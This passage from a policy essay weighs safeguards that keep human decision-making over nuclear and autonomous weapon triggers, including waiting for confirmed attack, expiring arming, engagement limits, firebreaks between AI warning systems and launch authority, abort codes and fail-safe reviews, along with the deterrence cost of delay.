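Of the proposed safeguards, deciding only after a confirmed attack, often called "decide under attack", would return the most choice to people. A president would wait for explosions or equally strong evidence of an attack before ordering retaliation, rather than acting on a warning alone. Kimball makes a related proposal that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Waiting would have shown that every false alarm from 1960 to 1995 was false, since nothing exploded. It also gives officials time to find out who attacked and whether the attack was deliberate.

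The approach depends on when a person gives the order. After the first warning, a president could order a strike to be carried out only if warheads land. That would prevent a strike based on a false alarm, but the order would still set up a triggered response. The president would have committed the country before knowing how large the attack was or whether the enemy was already offering to stop.

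Independent confirmation adds little delay when the sources report quickly, but for submarine-launched missiles it takes nearly all of the time available for a decision. It also works only if the sources are independent, and Shanahan's disclosure rule would help officers check that. An officer who knew that the same model had processed the satellite data and the radar data would count them as one source instead of two. If a machine compares the sources and then fires, confirmation makes the trigger more accurate but does not return any decision to people.

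### Limits on an armed system

When a system's arming expires, the officer who renews it must reconsider whether the likely attacker is still the same and whether an attack would still justify this response. Time limits can also greatly reduce the number of false triggers. In the invented example in which both sensors must agree but share a fault, a permanently armed system would respond to about 2.5 false alarms in 50 years. If people armed it only for a single month-long crisis in that period, the expected number would fall to about 0.004.

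But in the same example, only about one real attack in seven would come during the crisis, so an expiring trigger would miss most attacks unless people could respond by other means. They usually can when the response is retaliation. With a ship's gun, however, a missile that arrives just after the arming lapses may kill the crew, so a warning before the arming expires would be useful. Officers may also come to renew the arming by habit, without thinking about the questions they are supposed to reconsider.

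Limits on place and target type suit interception best. The expert group's December 2025 draft lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and would restrict autonomous weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter. A gun limited to two engagements can't keep repeating a mistake, but if three missiles arrive together, the third gets through. Commanders could raise the limit when they expect a large attack, but if they are wrong, the gun could make more mistakes before it has to stop.

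If a system holds fire by default, a human on the loop becomes a human in the loop, because the system can't fire without their approval. Kimball proposes enforcing this default with automated "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves, and with a physical gap between AI warning systems and launch authority. The Soviet rule that leaders couldn't launch without a signal from the warning system was a similar restraint. The weakness of requiring approval is that an attack might kill or cut off everyone able to give it. Pre-delegation addresses this by authorising more people to approve a launch, but this also increases the number who could launch by mistake.

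Waiting for approval by default is unsuitable for close-in defence, because approval would often come too late. It is probably better there to let the gun fire by default, but to keep it armed only when an attack is likely and no friendly aircraft are nearby.

A recall or abort lets people stop an attack after the weapon has left. Commanders can recall bombers, and safety officers can destroy test missiles that stray off course, but nobody can recall an American nuclear missile in flight. If commanders could destroy it in flight, a mistaken launch would be a terrifying incident instead of a war, provided that the other side waited to see what happened. But the other side's sensors would detect a real launch, and it might launch its own missiles before the abort took effect.

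Armed forces have resisted abort codes because an enemy who stole the codes could disarm them in the middle of a war. That danger is smaller for conventional weapons, because losing some missiles wouldn't end a country's deterrent. Under the December draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate autonomous weapons in time, or that the weapons can destroy or neutralise themselves. A self-destruct timer works without communications, but people can't use it to call off an attack they learn was an error.

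Fail-safe reviews examine a whole system for ways a fault, a mistake or a saboteur might cause a launch. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, led such a review of US nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in its defence act for 2022. A good review before November 1979 might have found that test data could reach NORAD's live displays. Shanahan wants such reviews to cover AI in neighbouring systems too, with teams of testers trying to make it fail. He warns, though, that no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

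Reviews do not let people decide any of the seven questions during an attack, but they help the people who set a trigger learn more about what they are setting. A country can also review its own systems without a treaty, without revealing them to anyone, and without giving up any weapons. Its enemies benefit too, since they would be the victims of a mistaken launch.

### The cost of waiting

The most serious objection to these safeguards is that an enemy could exploit the delay. If a president always waits for explosions before retaliating, an attacker can plan on destroying command posts and missiles in their silos, and perhaps killing the president. The country would then have fewer weapons left and fewer people who could order their use. An enemy who knew this might be more willing to attack.

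How much this matters depends on how many warheads would survive an attack. Suppose one country has 400 warheads in silos and 1,000 on submarines at sea, and an attack destroys nine-tenths of those in silos. If it waits, it loses 360 warheads and keeps 1,040, about three-quarters of its force, which leaves its deterrent largely intact. Another country has only 50 warheads, all on land, and the same attack would leave it with five. That country may feel that it has to launch on warning, and telling it to be patient won't help much unless it can first protect its missiles.

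Schelling's example shows when the loss could tempt an enemy. In it, an attacker gains 5 if the defender doesn't retaliate and loses 20 if it does. If waiting raised the chance of no retaliation from 10% to 30%, the attacker would still expect to lose 12.5. But if an unanswered attack gained 60 instead of 5, the same delay would turn an expected loss of 12 into an expected gain of 4. So the objection is serious for countries with vulnerable forces and enemies that have a great deal to gain.

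The case for keeping the option of launching on warning is weaker for the United States, whose official policy holds that enough forces would survive an attack to respond later. If the attack came from submarine-launched missiles, the president would have so little time to decide that giving up this option would take away very little real choice. Shanahan and Kimball both warn, however, that AI could help countries find each other's submarines and mobile missiles. If it does, waiting will become riskier, and governments that want people to have time to decide will need to invest in forces that can survive even if leaders don't respond quickly.
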